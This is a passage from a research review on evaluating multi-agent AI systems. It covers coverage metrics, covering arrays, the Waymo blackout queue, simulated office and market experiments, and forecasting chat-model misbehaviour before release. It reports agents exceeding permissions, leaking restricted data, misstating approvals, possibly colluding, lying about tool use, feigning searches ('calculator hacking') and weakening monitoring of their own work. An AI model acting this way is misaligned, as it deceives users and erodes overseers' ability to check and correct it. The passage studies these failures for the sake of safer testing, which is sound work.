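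| | Summary | Detailed results |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed-tool obligations shown | 54 of 75 (72%) | 45 of 65 (69%) |
| Delegation obligations shown | 36 of 48 (75%) | 31 of 41 (76%) |
| Forbidden calls provoked | 23 of 248 (9%) | 23 of 248 (9%) |
| All obligations, including 49 agents | 420 | 403 |

Only the detailed results add up to the stated total (49 + 65 + 248 + 41 = 403). They also match the sums over the ten workflows, so they are probably correct. The percentages are so similar that the choice hardly affects the conclusions.

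Targets were harder to reach when they were several handovers from the starting agent. In the four workflows where every target was at most one handover away, the tests covered all seven allowed-tool obligations. Eleven of the 20 missed allowed-tool obligations came from a single investment workflow. Many of those involved items that the test software could not call as ordinary tools, so a low coverage figure can reflect a limit of the test software.

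The restricted-tool result needs careful reading because one workflow supplies more than half of the 248 restrictions. In all ten workflows, the number of restrictions equals the number of agent-tool pairs that the developers had not allowed. The largest workflow has 12 agents and 12 tools, which makes 144 pairs, of which 12 are allowed and 132 restricted. It accounts for only six of the 23 violations. In the other nine workflows, the tests triggered 17 forbidden calls from 116 restrictions, or about 15%.

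Some of the other 225 restrictions may not have been tested. Refusals and blocks count as evidence under the definition of C3, but the experiment counted only attempted forbidden calls. If the triage agent sent a tempting request straight to the right specialist, the count stayed at zero and the restriction may never have been tested. The reported 9% is therefore a rate of provoked violations, and C3 coverage by the original definition remains unknown.

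A workflow can score zero even when one of its agents commits a violation. The airline workflow scored zero out of four, but in a test aimed at the seat-booking agent, the triage agent tried to use the lookup tool, which it is not allowed to use. This attempt was recorded as "off-target" and left out of the score.

The test software replaced the tools with dummies that recorded each attempt and refused forbidden ones. In a real workflow that never gives an agent the forbidden tool, the same attempt might fail. The experiment also ran each evaluation once, with GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. It shows that the method can expose weak boundaries, but not how often current agents would cross them.

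### What full structural coverage leaves untested

In principle, a single conversation could satisfy nine of the airline's 13 obligations if the customer asks about baggage, returns to triage, changes a seat and returns to triage again. Four more tests could cover the restrictions and bring coverage to 100%. These tests still wouldn't include the two requests in the opposite order, a customer who changes their mind halfway, or two customers who want the same seat. A conversation with five visits to a specialist already has 2⁵ = 32 possible orders.

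The criteria also don't measure whether the answers are right. When Kahani and Bagherzadeh made the airline's tools return garbled data, the agent sometimes turned it into a plausible reply. The test still passed, because the agent had called the right tool, had not crashed and had not shown the customer the raw error.

*FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) goes further by counting whole paths through a group of agents. One example is a video-making program with a script writer, a voice actor, a graphic designer and a director. There is one valid path if the order is fixed, and two if the voice actor and the designer can swap places. The director has to speak twice in a row at the end, once to produce the video and once to stop, but the program's settings forbid any agent to do so, so the agents get stuck in a loop. A test could use every agent and every tool and still miss this, unless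 it also checked that the program stopped.

FLARE covered 96.9% of the listed paths in 16 small applications and found 56 failures other than crashes. Of these, 41 involved one agent's task or tool use, and 15 involved the order of speakers or the end of the conversation. The best of three older testing tools covered 87.4% of the paths, but all three could detect only crashes. Most of FLARE's advantage therefore seems to come from its ability to detect other failures, which coverage does not measure.

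A language model writes FLARE's list of possible behaviours and paths and judges which ones occurred. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 3 Pro in this role, path coverage fell from 96.9% to 90.6% and coverage of individual agents' behaviours fell from 91.4% to 81.6%, but the number of failures found, excluding crashes, rose from 56 to 67. As with the categories in the HighD traffic data, the coverage percentage depends on who or what wrote the list.

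Ordinary code coverage is easier to compare, because the program defines the total. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured it in ten widely used agent systems, five of them multi-agent. The study concentrated on code that depends on a language model's output, for example to choose a tool or pass on a task. The developers' own tests ran 44% of the lines in this code on average, ranging from 5% to 93% across systems. The tests detected 34% of the faults that the researchers planted in it. Code that coordinates agents was among the parts with larger gaps in testing.

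Their test generator increased coverage and found 122 bugs, 88 of them previously unknown. It also detected 43 of 250 past bugs in the systems, while the best existing generator detected two. Running more of the code clearly helps, but the generator still missed most of the known bugs.

### Which models meet in a test

The graph shows "the triage agent" as one thing, although different language models could play that role. With M models and N roles, there are M^N possible line-ups, as *MALBO* (2025) notes. For example, a group with a planner, a researcher, a writer, a checker and a publisher, each of which could run on any of four models, has 4⁵ = 1,024 possible line-ups.

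*AgentAssay* (2026) defines model coverage as the number of models tested divided by the number the agent is meant to support. This can be misleading for a group of agents. With four supported models and five roles, testers could run one group per model, using that model in every role, and reach 100% coverage even though no two different models had interacted. *AgentAssay* combines model coverage with four other measures in a geometric mean. If testers use only one of the four models and score 100% on the other measures, the overall score is 0.25^(1/5), or about 76%.

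Software testers have a better method for combinations, called a covering array. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) describes it as a set of tests that includes every combination of a chosen number of values, such as every pair. Five roles form ten pairs of roles, and each pair can have 16 combinations of models, so there are 160 pairs to cover. One line-up contains ten of them, which means that at least 16 line-ups are necessary. Sixteen are also enough. In this table, each cell gives the models for the writer, checker and publisher, in that order:

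| | Researcher A | Researcher B | Researcher C | Researcher D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Planner A** | A, A, A | B, C, D | C, D, B | D, B, C |
| **Planner B** | B, B, B | A, D, C | D, C, A | C, A, D |
| **Planner C** | C, C, C | D, A, B | A, B, D | B, D, A |
| **Planner D** | D, D, D | C, B, A | B, A, C | A, C, B |

For any two roles, every combination of models appears exactly once. A tester who starts with one default line-up and changes one role at a time also needs 16 line-ups, but covers only 70 of the 160 pairs.

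The tests would miss a failure that occurs only when the planner runs on A, the researcher on B and the writer on C, because the table's only line-up with planner A and researcher B runs the writer on B. There are 640 three-role combinations, and the 16 line-ups include 160 of them, or 25%. Sixteen line-ups chosen at random would include any particular combination about 22% of the time, so choosing them carefully helps very little here. Covering all 640 takes at least 64 line-ups, and 64 well-chosen ones are enough.

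Whether pairs are sufficient depends on how many factors it takes to cause a failure. According to *TestifAI* (2026), the method assumes that most failures involve only a few factors. That may hold for a program's settings, but it is less obvious for agents that check one another. If the planner gives a vague instruction and the researcher fills the gap with a guess, a good checker will stop the error. A failure therefore also requires a weak checker, so it involves at least three agents.

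A dangerous combination that fails in one run out of 20 will usually pass a single run, so including each combination once is not enough either. Thirty runs would catch the failure about 79% of the time, but 30 runs of each of the 64 line-ups make 1,920 runs for one task.

The list of models can also change after the tests. If an outside company supplies the researcher agent and moves it to a fifth model, this creates 16 pairs that no test has included. Covering them takes at least four more line-ups, and the company's partners will know to run these only if it tells them about the change.

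## Which failures arise only between agents, and how could near misses be scored?

Suppose a company lets each of its five customer-service agents pay an unhappy customer up to $15, and caps the total for any one customer at $40. Testers check the agents separately, and none of them ever pays more than $15. A customer who complains to three of them can still collect $45, which is over the cap. The testers missed this because they checked each agent's payments but not the total across agents.

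Passing a test of one agent supports a claim about the group only if someone also shows how the agents' actions combine. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) go further in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, which reviews 40 benchmarks. They write that dangers such as collusion and cascading failures "cannot be predicted from single-agent safety evaluations", but they did not test this claim. It is too strong as a general rule, because anyone who knew the limits and the cap could have predicted the overpayment with simple arithmetic.

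Picking the safest model for every role doesn't solve the problem either. When Li, Fung and colleagues ran twelve models on four safety benchmarks, the models' rankings hardly agreed across benchmarks (agreement was 0.10, where 1 is full agreement). A group can be safer than its members if one agent catches another's mistakes.

### Four mechanisms

**Errors pass from one agent to the next.** *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a study of simulated office workflows, describes a finance manager who was personally inclined to support an 18% discount that the pricing committee had not approved. One agent's summary left out the lack of committee approval, the customer database then listed the request as reviewed, and the final email told the customer that the discount was approved. A test that gave the email-writing agent correct records would not have revealed this failure.

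**Copies of one model can fail together.** If three copies check a contract, all three may miss the same problem, much as cars with the same software can all misread the same lane closure. Copies can also cause harm by all doing something at the same moment that would be harmless if only one did it.

**Agents adapt to one another.** If purchasing agents tend to accept the first offer they receive, sellers gain more from answering quickly than from lowering their prices. Once the sellers change their behavior, tests against the old sellers no longer represent the market.

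**Agents collude, or their aims conflict.** Two agents that need each other's approval for spending may start to approve everything. Each approval can look reasonable on its own, so the collusion is visible only in the pattern of approvals.

Each mechanism needs a different test. Testers can find chain errors by giving agents slightly wrong inputs, but they need many agents running at once to find common failures. Testing for adaptation requires repeated rounds with partners that learn, and testing for collusion requires measuring what happens to people outside the group.

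### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many copies of Waymo's driving system failed at once. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a remote assistant before proceeding. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars held up traffic while they waited for an answer. The company had introduced the confirmations as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

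In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. The first hours went fairly smoothly, but at about 5 p.m. the requests began to rise well above their usual volume, and at about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its rides.

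The city's transport agency counted 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold, so the hotline was a second shared resource that ran short. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the source of these figures, warns that city staff had more urgent work than recording such incidents, and that it is hard to separate the cars' effects from those of the outage.

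A simple queue shows how this can happen without any car making a mistake. The rates have to be invented, because none of the seven companies that answered a US senator's questions disclosed how often assistants step in, as Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported. Let N be the number of cars, r the requests per car per minute, s the minutes an assistant needs for each request, and c the number of assistants:

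Load = N × r × s / c

If the load stays above 1, requests arrive faster than the assistants can answer them. Take 800 cars and ten assistants who need half a minute per request, so that together they can answer 20 requests a minute:

| Situation | Requests per minute | Load |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day: each car asks every 80 minutes | 10 | 0.5 |
| Small outage: 200 cars ask every 20 minutes, the rest every 80 | 17.5 | 0.875 |
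| Large outage: all 800 cars ask every 20 minutes | 40 | 2 |

In the large outage, the queue grows by 20 cars a minute at first. Its growth slows as more cars wait, because a waiting car sends no new requests, and the queue levels off at 400 cars. Half the fleet is then standing still, and each car waits about 20 minutes for an answer that takes half a minute to give.

A test with one car would show a half-minute pause every 20 minutes, which seems harmless. A test with 200 affected cars would probably pass too. The assistants fall behind only when the outage affects more than about 270 cars, so experience with small outages is of little use for predicting the effects of a large one.

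The real situation may have been worse than a plain queue, because stopped cars also obstruct others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in images from that day. He speculates that poor handling of the queue could make delays spiral, and that a system treating each car as independent may struggle to decide which one to free first. Philip Koopman, a self-driving vehicle safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars.

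Waymo has reduced the number of requests instead of hiring more assistants. In the example, it would need more than twice as many. It can now mark a region as blacked out, and a sudden rise in requests triggers an internal alert. A Waymo director said that cars at dark signals in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This should prevent the same backlog, but it also removes a human check in the conditions for which Waymo added it. The 7,000 crossings are only partial evidence that the cars can do without that check, because assistants confirmed some of them.

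The hotline needed a separate remedy. From July 2026, a California law requires operators to let first responders reach a human within 30 seconds (KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026)). That same month, San Francisco's mayor asked for statewide robotaxi standards for major events and emergencies, after Waymo cars were involved in gridlock on the Fourth of July (ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026)).

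### Agents in a simulated office

EAIR tests whether language-model agents break an organisation's rules when each of them sees only part of the work. Ma and colleagues built five simulated workflows and ran them with ten language models from seven vendors, including GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The main experiments comprised 1,020 runs:

| Workflow | Failure | Runs with the failure |
|---|---|---|
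| Several agents compensate one customer | Their payments together exceed a shared cap | 47 of 60 (78%) |
| A reviewer investigates an incident | The report wrongly blames a vendor, as a vice-president with power over the reviewer had claimed | 24 of 120 (20%) |
| Agents pass on a discount request | The final email misstates whether the discount was approved or submitted | 38 of 150 (25%) |
| An agent asks a specialist on someone's behalf | Restricted information reaches a person who may not see it | 70 of 90 (78%) |
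| Agents choose a contract reviewer | The work bypasses the reviewer who has the necessary policy evidence | 149 of 240 (62%) |

All ten models produced each of these failures at least once, except the false blame, which six produced. No model was the safest in all five workflows.

The records can also be used to trace where errors began. In the discount workflow, 3 of 146 first summaries misstated the decision, but 43 of 150 entries in the customer database did. The decision most often first changed in the database's status field. In the restricted-information workflow, the specialist could check what the person asking was allowed to see, but it did not do so in any of the 90 runs. The agent that relayed the answers forwarded 70 of the 73 improper disclosures.

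Ma and colleagues designed the workflows to provoke failures, so these percentages do not estimate how often such failures would occur in real offices. The customer in the compensation workflow, for example, was an opportunist. Some of the failures also may not arise only between agents. The compensation agents could look up earlier payments but did so less often under stronger performance pressure. Testing a single agent under pressure might have revealed this, but not how much money the group would pay out.

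The incident workflow gives clearer evidence of an interaction, because the researchers kept the claim the same and changed who made it. When an intern blamed the vendor, the final report also blamed the vendor in 1.7% of runs, compared with 20% when the powerful vice-president made the claim. In a follow-up that tried to separate the effect of power from that of job title, power raised the rate of wrong attributions by 25 percentage points, but with only 48 runs this could be chance (p = 0.07).

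Ma and colleagues then repaired the workflows without changing the models. For example, the restricted-information workflow now passed on the permissions of the person asking along with the question. After the repairs, the targeted failures occurred in 3 of 100 new runs, all in the discount workflow. This is good evidence that workflow design matters as much as the choice of model, but weaker evidence that the repaired workflows are safe. Each had only 20 runs with one fixed set-up, and 20 clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14% at 95% confidence. New audits of the same 100 runs also reported 30 other problems.

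### Simulated markets and unfamiliar partners

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studies a market in which agents act for both buyers and sellers. A buyer's agent looks for a restaurant or contractor, exchanges messages with the sellers' agents, receives offers and pays. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The researchers ran each experiment five times, with models such as GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

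They measured what each purchase was worth to the customer:

Utility = V × F − P

V is the value of having the whole need met, which the researchers set at twice the average price of the desired items. F is 1 if the purchase includes every required item and feature, and 0 otherwise. P is the price paid. If the items cost $20 on average and the agent finds them all for $18, the utility is $40 − $18 = $22. If one required feature is missing, the utility is −$18. The researchers had created all the customers and businesses, so they could compare the total utility of all purchases with the best possible outcome.

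When the agents received the three best matches directly, some models came close to the highest possible total utility. With a realistic search, increasing the number of results from three to 100 reduced total utility by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4.

One likely reason is a strong preference for whichever offer came first. Depending on the model and market, agents chose the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever chose the third. Even in the most balanced case, they chose the first 4.5 times as often as the third. Testing a buyer's agent with a single seller would never reveal this preference. The experiment also included dishonest sellers. Stronger models mostly resisted their manipulation, but some weaker ones could be led to send all their payments to these sellers.

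Bansal and colleagues point out that the preference would reward sellers for speed over quality. Their experiment measured this weakness, but it could not show sellers learning to exploit it, because neither side learned from earlier deals.

The 2024 Concordia contest tested whether agents could cooperate with partners they had never met. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes five text-based settings, including price haggling, a labour dispute and two villages that have to form an alliance. All 25 teams used the same small language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and wrote the program around it. They could practise on public scenarios, but the organisers judged them on 14 others, with background characters the teams had not seen.

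An agent could enter a scenario as a "visitor" or a "resident". As a visitor, it joined a majority that behaved differently, and it had to recognise their customs. As a resident, it belonged to a majority of copies of itself and met a few outsiders. An agent that adapts well as a visitor may still do badly as a resident, for example if every copy waits for another to move first.

The average score was 0.426, where 0 is the lowest possible result in a scenario and 1 is the highest. Only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline agent. Several participants reported much higher scores in the practice scenarios, which suggests that they had fitted their agents to familiar partners.

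The score is now mainly of historical interest, since we can infer little about current agents from a small 2024 model. The design is still useful because developers can't tune an agent to partners that testers keep secret until the final test. Comparing final scores with practice scores then gives some idea of how well the results carry over to new partners.

### Five possible near-miss scores

Five scores could play the part of time to collision for interacting agents. They differ in how much anyone has measured:

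| Score | What it counts | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked attempts | Forbidden actions or errors that a later check stopped | Measured in simulated workflows |
| Steps to the irreversible | Steps left before an action that no one can undo | Suggestion |
| Spread | How many later agents or records repeat an error | Measured in simulated workflows |
| Reviewer load | Requests compared with what reviewers can handle | Waymo monitors request surges, suggestion for language-model agents |
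| Market departure | Distance from the competitive outcome | Distance from the best outcome measured in a simulated market, use as a sign of collusion is a suggestion |

The coordination-graph study by Kahani and Bagherzadeh counted forbidden tool calls that its test software refused. EAIR also records whether a later step stopped an error, so its results can show whether counts like this track harm. Later steps stopped 60 of 96 handoff errors in the discount workflow, but only 3 of 73 disclosures in the restricted-information workflow. Treating each stopped error as a sign of danger would therefore have ranked the discount workflow as far more dangerous, even though 25% of its runs failed, compared with 78% of the restricted-information runs.

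The share of errors stopped is more informative, at 63% and 4%. But testers can only calculate it if they find the errors that got through, which is easy in a simulation with known answers and hard in a real office. The score also misses harm caused entirely by permitted actions. In the example with the $15 limit, the agents overpay the customer and no payment is blocked.

Li, Fung and colleagues stress that agents can take actions that no filter can undo, such as deleting a file, sending an email or moving money. Testers could record how many steps remained before such an action when someone stopped the error. For example, if a wrong discount is caught in the database, two steps remain, the draft and the final email. If it is caught in the draft, only the email remains.

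Counting the remaining steps assumes that each is equally likely to catch the error. If k checks remain and each catches the error with probability q, independently of the others, the error gets through with probability (1 − q)ᵏ. Two checks that each catch 4% of errors, about the same rate as the relay agent in EAIR, let 92% through. A single check that catches 60% lets only 40% through, so in this case the situation with more steps left is more dangerous.

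Time also matters, because software can take ten steps before a person has read the first message. A closer equivalent of the brake threat number would be the time needed to intervene divided by the time left. If a reviewer needs five minutes and the agents will send the payment in 20 seconds, the ratio is 15, and the reviewer can't stop the payment. Like time to collision, this ratio depends on a prediction of what the other agents will do next.

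EAIR tracked errors from one stage to the next. In the contract workflow, 149 of 240 runs bypassed the right reviewer, but the failure continued through every later stage to approval in only six. Scoring runs by how far the failure spread would distinguish these six from the other 143, which a count of routing mistakes would not do.

A failure can, however, cause serious harm without spreading far. For example, restricted information can reach the wrong person through a single relay agent. Spread is also hard to measure when agents run on the same model, because if two agents make the same false statement, one may have copied the other or each may have made the mistake independently. Testers could check by correcting the statement before it reaches the second agent and rerunning the workflow.

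**Reviewer load.** During the blackout, requests rose above their usual level at about 5 p.m., and the city received most of its incident reports between 6 and 8 p.m. An alert based on load could have given about an hour's warning of the worst period, but it would have come too late for the firefighters sent to the substation, who found a Waymo car in their way at about 2:20 p.m.

One blackout can't establish how reliable such an alert is, and for language-model agents a low load on a channel may be a bad sign. The specialist agents in EAIR never used the channel for checking permissions, and they disclosed restricted information in most runs. Testers would need to count the cases in which an agent should have checked permissions, as well as those in which it did.

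**Market departure.** If sellers' agents collude, prices should rise above the competitive level. A simple index compares the observed price p with the competitive price p_c and the price p_m that would maximise the sellers' joint profit:

Departure = (p − p_c) / (p_m − p_c)

With a competitive price of €10, a joint-profit price of €16 and an observed price of €13, the index is 0.5. Ma and colleagues cite earlier work documenting collusion between language-model agents, but they did not test for it. Bansal and colleagues did not measure price collusion either.

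A high index is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove collusion. In the Magentic market, customers using some models lost around half of the possible benefit when they had more options, although the sellers had no opportunity to learn to coordinate. Buyers that accept the first offer could also keep prices high without any agreement between the sellers. Testers could replace one seller with an agent programmed to undercut the others, or cut the sellers' communication, and see whether prices fall. To calculate the competitive price, they also need the sellers' costs, which they can usually know only in a simulation. The index can't detect collusion that doesn't involve prices, such as agents always approving each other's spending.

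### Linking the scores to real harm

None of these scores has been validated against losses in deployment. Each needs its own validation, because evidence that blocked attempts predict data leaks would not show that reviewer load predicts them too. As with near misses on the road, validating a score requires showing that what it measures shares causes with the losses and correlates strongly with them.

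Testers could choose a near-miss score and a warning threshold in advance, record the score in many deployments of one kind, and later compare it with the money lost or the data disclosed. They would have to use deployments that were not used to set the threshold, and repeat the comparison when the models or permissions change. A repair can also make the score a worse predictor of losses. If a company adds a reliable block on forbidden payments, its agents may attempt them as often as before while the losses from them fall to zero.

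## Do simulations before release predict how language models behave in use?

OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) compares forecasts of how often a new chat model would misbehave in each of 20 ways with how often it did in actual use. Outsiders lack such forecasts and counts for robotaxis. The forecasts come from running the new model on recorded real conversations before its release, a method the paper calls deployment simulation. The comparison tests the fourth premise, that simulated verdicts hold in reality, but only for one model answering people.

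### Replaying conversations with a new model

The method has five steps:

1. The researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. Auditing software searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the list.
4. For each kind on the list, another language model with fixed instructions labels every reply. The share of bad replies is the forecast, which the researchers then freeze.
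5. After the release, they apply the same instructions to the new model's real replies and compare the two rates.

If 16 of 100,000 regenerated replies help someone plan a violent crime, for example, the forecast is 16 per 100,000.

A random sample of real messages already has roughly the right mix of situations, so nobody has to list scenario categories or estimate how common each one is. Williams and colleagues say that coverage with such a sample depends mostly on whether it is large enough and whether the audit detects what is in it. The final comparison resembles risk estimation fidelity, the check on overall failure rates that Zhao and colleagues proposed for driving simulators.

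The study used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which were released between August 2025 and March 2026. It left out business accounts, the coding product Codex, software that calls the models directly, and conversations with attached files, so it misses much of the work that people give to agents. The 20 categories range from hate and self-harm to "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched.

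Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind, since the tests on earlier releases were retrospective. The researchers registered a first version on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The final forecasts therefore came after the release, but the researchers could not have fitted them to the results.

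### How good were the forecasts?

The simplest question for a release decision is whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared their method, deployment simulation, with "challenging prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 comparable cases, the actual rate of misbehaviour changed by at least a factor of 1.5. Deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of these cases (92%), compared with seven (54%) for the challenging prompts.

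Three of the six wrong predictions from the challenging prompts concerned extremism. None of the models gave extremist replies to those prompts, so the prediction each time was no change. Without these three cases, deployment simulation still does better, with nine of ten predictions correct against seven of ten for the challenging prompts, but 13 cases are too few to say how much better it is.

The forecast and actual rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs of category and release. A high correlation is easy to get here because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the forecasts and about 0.87 for GPT-5.2's rates reused without changes.

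Copying the old rates was in fact hard to beat. Deployment simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It won in eight of the 11 categories whose rates had changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and in only three of the other nine. These are some of its best and worst results, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
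|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row is the best argument for the method, because lying about tools more than tripled between the two models and a developer who assumed no change would have missed the increase. In the last row, the forecast was 21 times too low and got the direction of change wrong, which is the strongest reason not to rely on the method.

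The overall comparison depends heavily on the fabricated-facts category, because the scoring rule gives common behaviours more weight. If the forecast for that category had repeated the old rate, deployment simulation would have had the better average. The researchers had miscopied the old rate for this category as 74 instead of 267.7, and correcting it made their own method look worse. They also corrected the challenging-prompts estimates after seeing the outcomes. Deployment simulation still beat those estimates in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), but the researchers say this result no longer counts as confirmation.

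Of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, 15 were within a factor of two of the actual rate, compared with 13 for the old rates. The other five were all too low. Underestimates are worse for safety than overestimates, so a developer who used the method would have reason to add a margin to each forecast.

### Where the largest errors came from

A forecast can fail because people use the new model differently or because the simulation treats the model differently from the real product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations, which they could do only after the release. The ratio of forecast to actual rate then splits into two factors:

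forecast / actual = (forecast / replay on own conversations) × (replay on own conversations / actual)

The ratio of the replay rate to the forecast reflects the change in conversations, and the ratio of the actual rate to the replay rate reflects the simulated environment. If the forecast is 5 per 100,000, the replay gives 10 and the actual rate is 100, then the older conversations account for a factor of two and the environment for a factor of ten. The two errors can also cancel out, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that the simulation is faithful.

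The simulated environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the replies and the software behind the real product, and they have since fixed it. Tools are a harder problem because a model that can browse the web gets different pages in a simulation than it did on the day of the conversation, and its next action may depend on them.

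Conversations also change while a model is in use. The median variation in a category's rate during one model's use was larger than the median change from one model to the next, although changes to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

### Simulated tools and borrowed conversations

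An agent that edits files and sends requests can't safely replay its work on live systems, because it could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. The simulator could use the original session, a copy of the code from the same date, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only versions of network services.

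To check realism, the researchers showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 one real and one simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. The judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time without the additional information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, about the rate expected from guessing.

But the simulator also ran on GPT-5.4, and the researchers had tuned it against this judge over eight rounds, so the simulator and the judge may overlook the same mistakes. As with simulated camera images, looking real matters less than producing the right verdicts. The researchers report that replaying GPT-5.4 on its own sessions gave rates of misbehaviour similar to the real ones. This is evidence that the simulated tools work, but it doesn't test a forecast for a new model.

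Outside evaluators usually can't access a company's conversations, so the researchers tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the predicted direction of change was right 63.9% of the time. That may be accurate enough to tell common problems from rare ones, but it is a weak basis for estimating any particular rate.

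For coding agents, the choice of recordings can matter much more. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) looked for agents that weakened the monitoring or review of their work without permission. Severe cases occurred in 1.9% of 4,990 sessions from a public dataset but in none of 3,671 sessions at Transluce, the organisation that ran the study. By the 3/n rule, the Transluce rate is probably below 0.08%, less than a twentieth of the rate in the public dataset. The users and models differed, so we can't tell why the rates did, but a forecast from one group would have been badly wrong for the other.

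### Behaviour too rare to sample

An audit can miss rare misbehaviour, but Williams and colleagues assume that theirs will find any new kind that appears at least ten times. They collected 700,000 conversations after GPT-5.4's release. In that sample, a kind that occurs in 0.00286% of replies would appear about 20 times on average, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The audit found no new kind, so if the assumption holds, there is probably none above that rate.

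The assumption has little support so far. Calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, is the only significant new misbehaviour the researchers know of in these releases. They showed that the audit would have found it before release, but the behaviour was fairly common and they already knew about it.

A catastrophic failure might occur once in ten million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have about a 10% chance of containing at least one such failure, yet a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce ten daily. It could help to oversample risky conversations and correct for it afterwards, as importance sampling does for cut-ins. Williams and colleagues leave this to future work.

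Another approach extrapolates from cases that did not quite happen. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate for each test query the probability that the model will produce the unwanted behaviour. Most of these probabilities are tiny, so a single run per query would show nothing. But the highest probability in a set tends to rise predictably as the set grows. If p is the highest probability among n queries, the forecast takes the form:

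−ln p = C × n^(−k)

C and k come from fitting a straight line to the most dangerous test queries on a log-log plot. Here is an invented case in which −ln p halves each time the number of queries grows tenfold:

| Queries | −ln p | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16 | 0.00001% |
| 10,000 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 100,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 13.5% |

A tester with 10,000 queries would probably never see the behaviour, even from the query most likely to produce it. Among a million queries, the one most likely to produce it would do so about once in seven attempts.

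This method has the same weakness as extrapolating from near misses to crashes, because both assume that a linear trend continues beyond the data. Jones and colleagues say that future forecasts could include uncertainty estimates and test whether the evaluation queries have reached the extreme tail. They also hope that past queries will represent future ones for many kinds of risk. That is plausible for a chat service whose users have stable habits, but less plausible when another agent writes the queries and changes its approach after each refusal.

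### When other agents answer back

Deployment simulation regenerates one reply and then stops. Suppose the old model in a purchasing agent accepted a seller's price and the new one asks for a discount. A grader can judge whether the request is honest, but not whether the seller's agent would agree, make a worse offer or break off the negotiation, because the seller's agent never receives the request.

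When a simulation starts at the tenth turn of a recorded negotiation, the new model continues from nine turns written by the old one, so the simulation can't show failures that start with a mistake the new model would have made in those turns. If several agents change models at once, the other side's recorded messages may also be ones that no agent would now send.

Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement. That result concerns people chatting with a model and may not apply to interacting agents, because a second agent may act on a strange answer, for example by paying an invoice, when a person might ask again.

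The 20 categories also describe faults in a single reply, so none of them covers the case of the customer-service agents whose permitted payments together exceed the cap. Even for ordinary faults, a rate per reply is hard to convert into a rate per negotiation. If 0.1% of replies contain a false statement and the mistakes are independent, about 2% of 20-reply negotiations would contain at least one. If one false statement makes the next more likely, the same number of false statements would fall in fewer negotiations.

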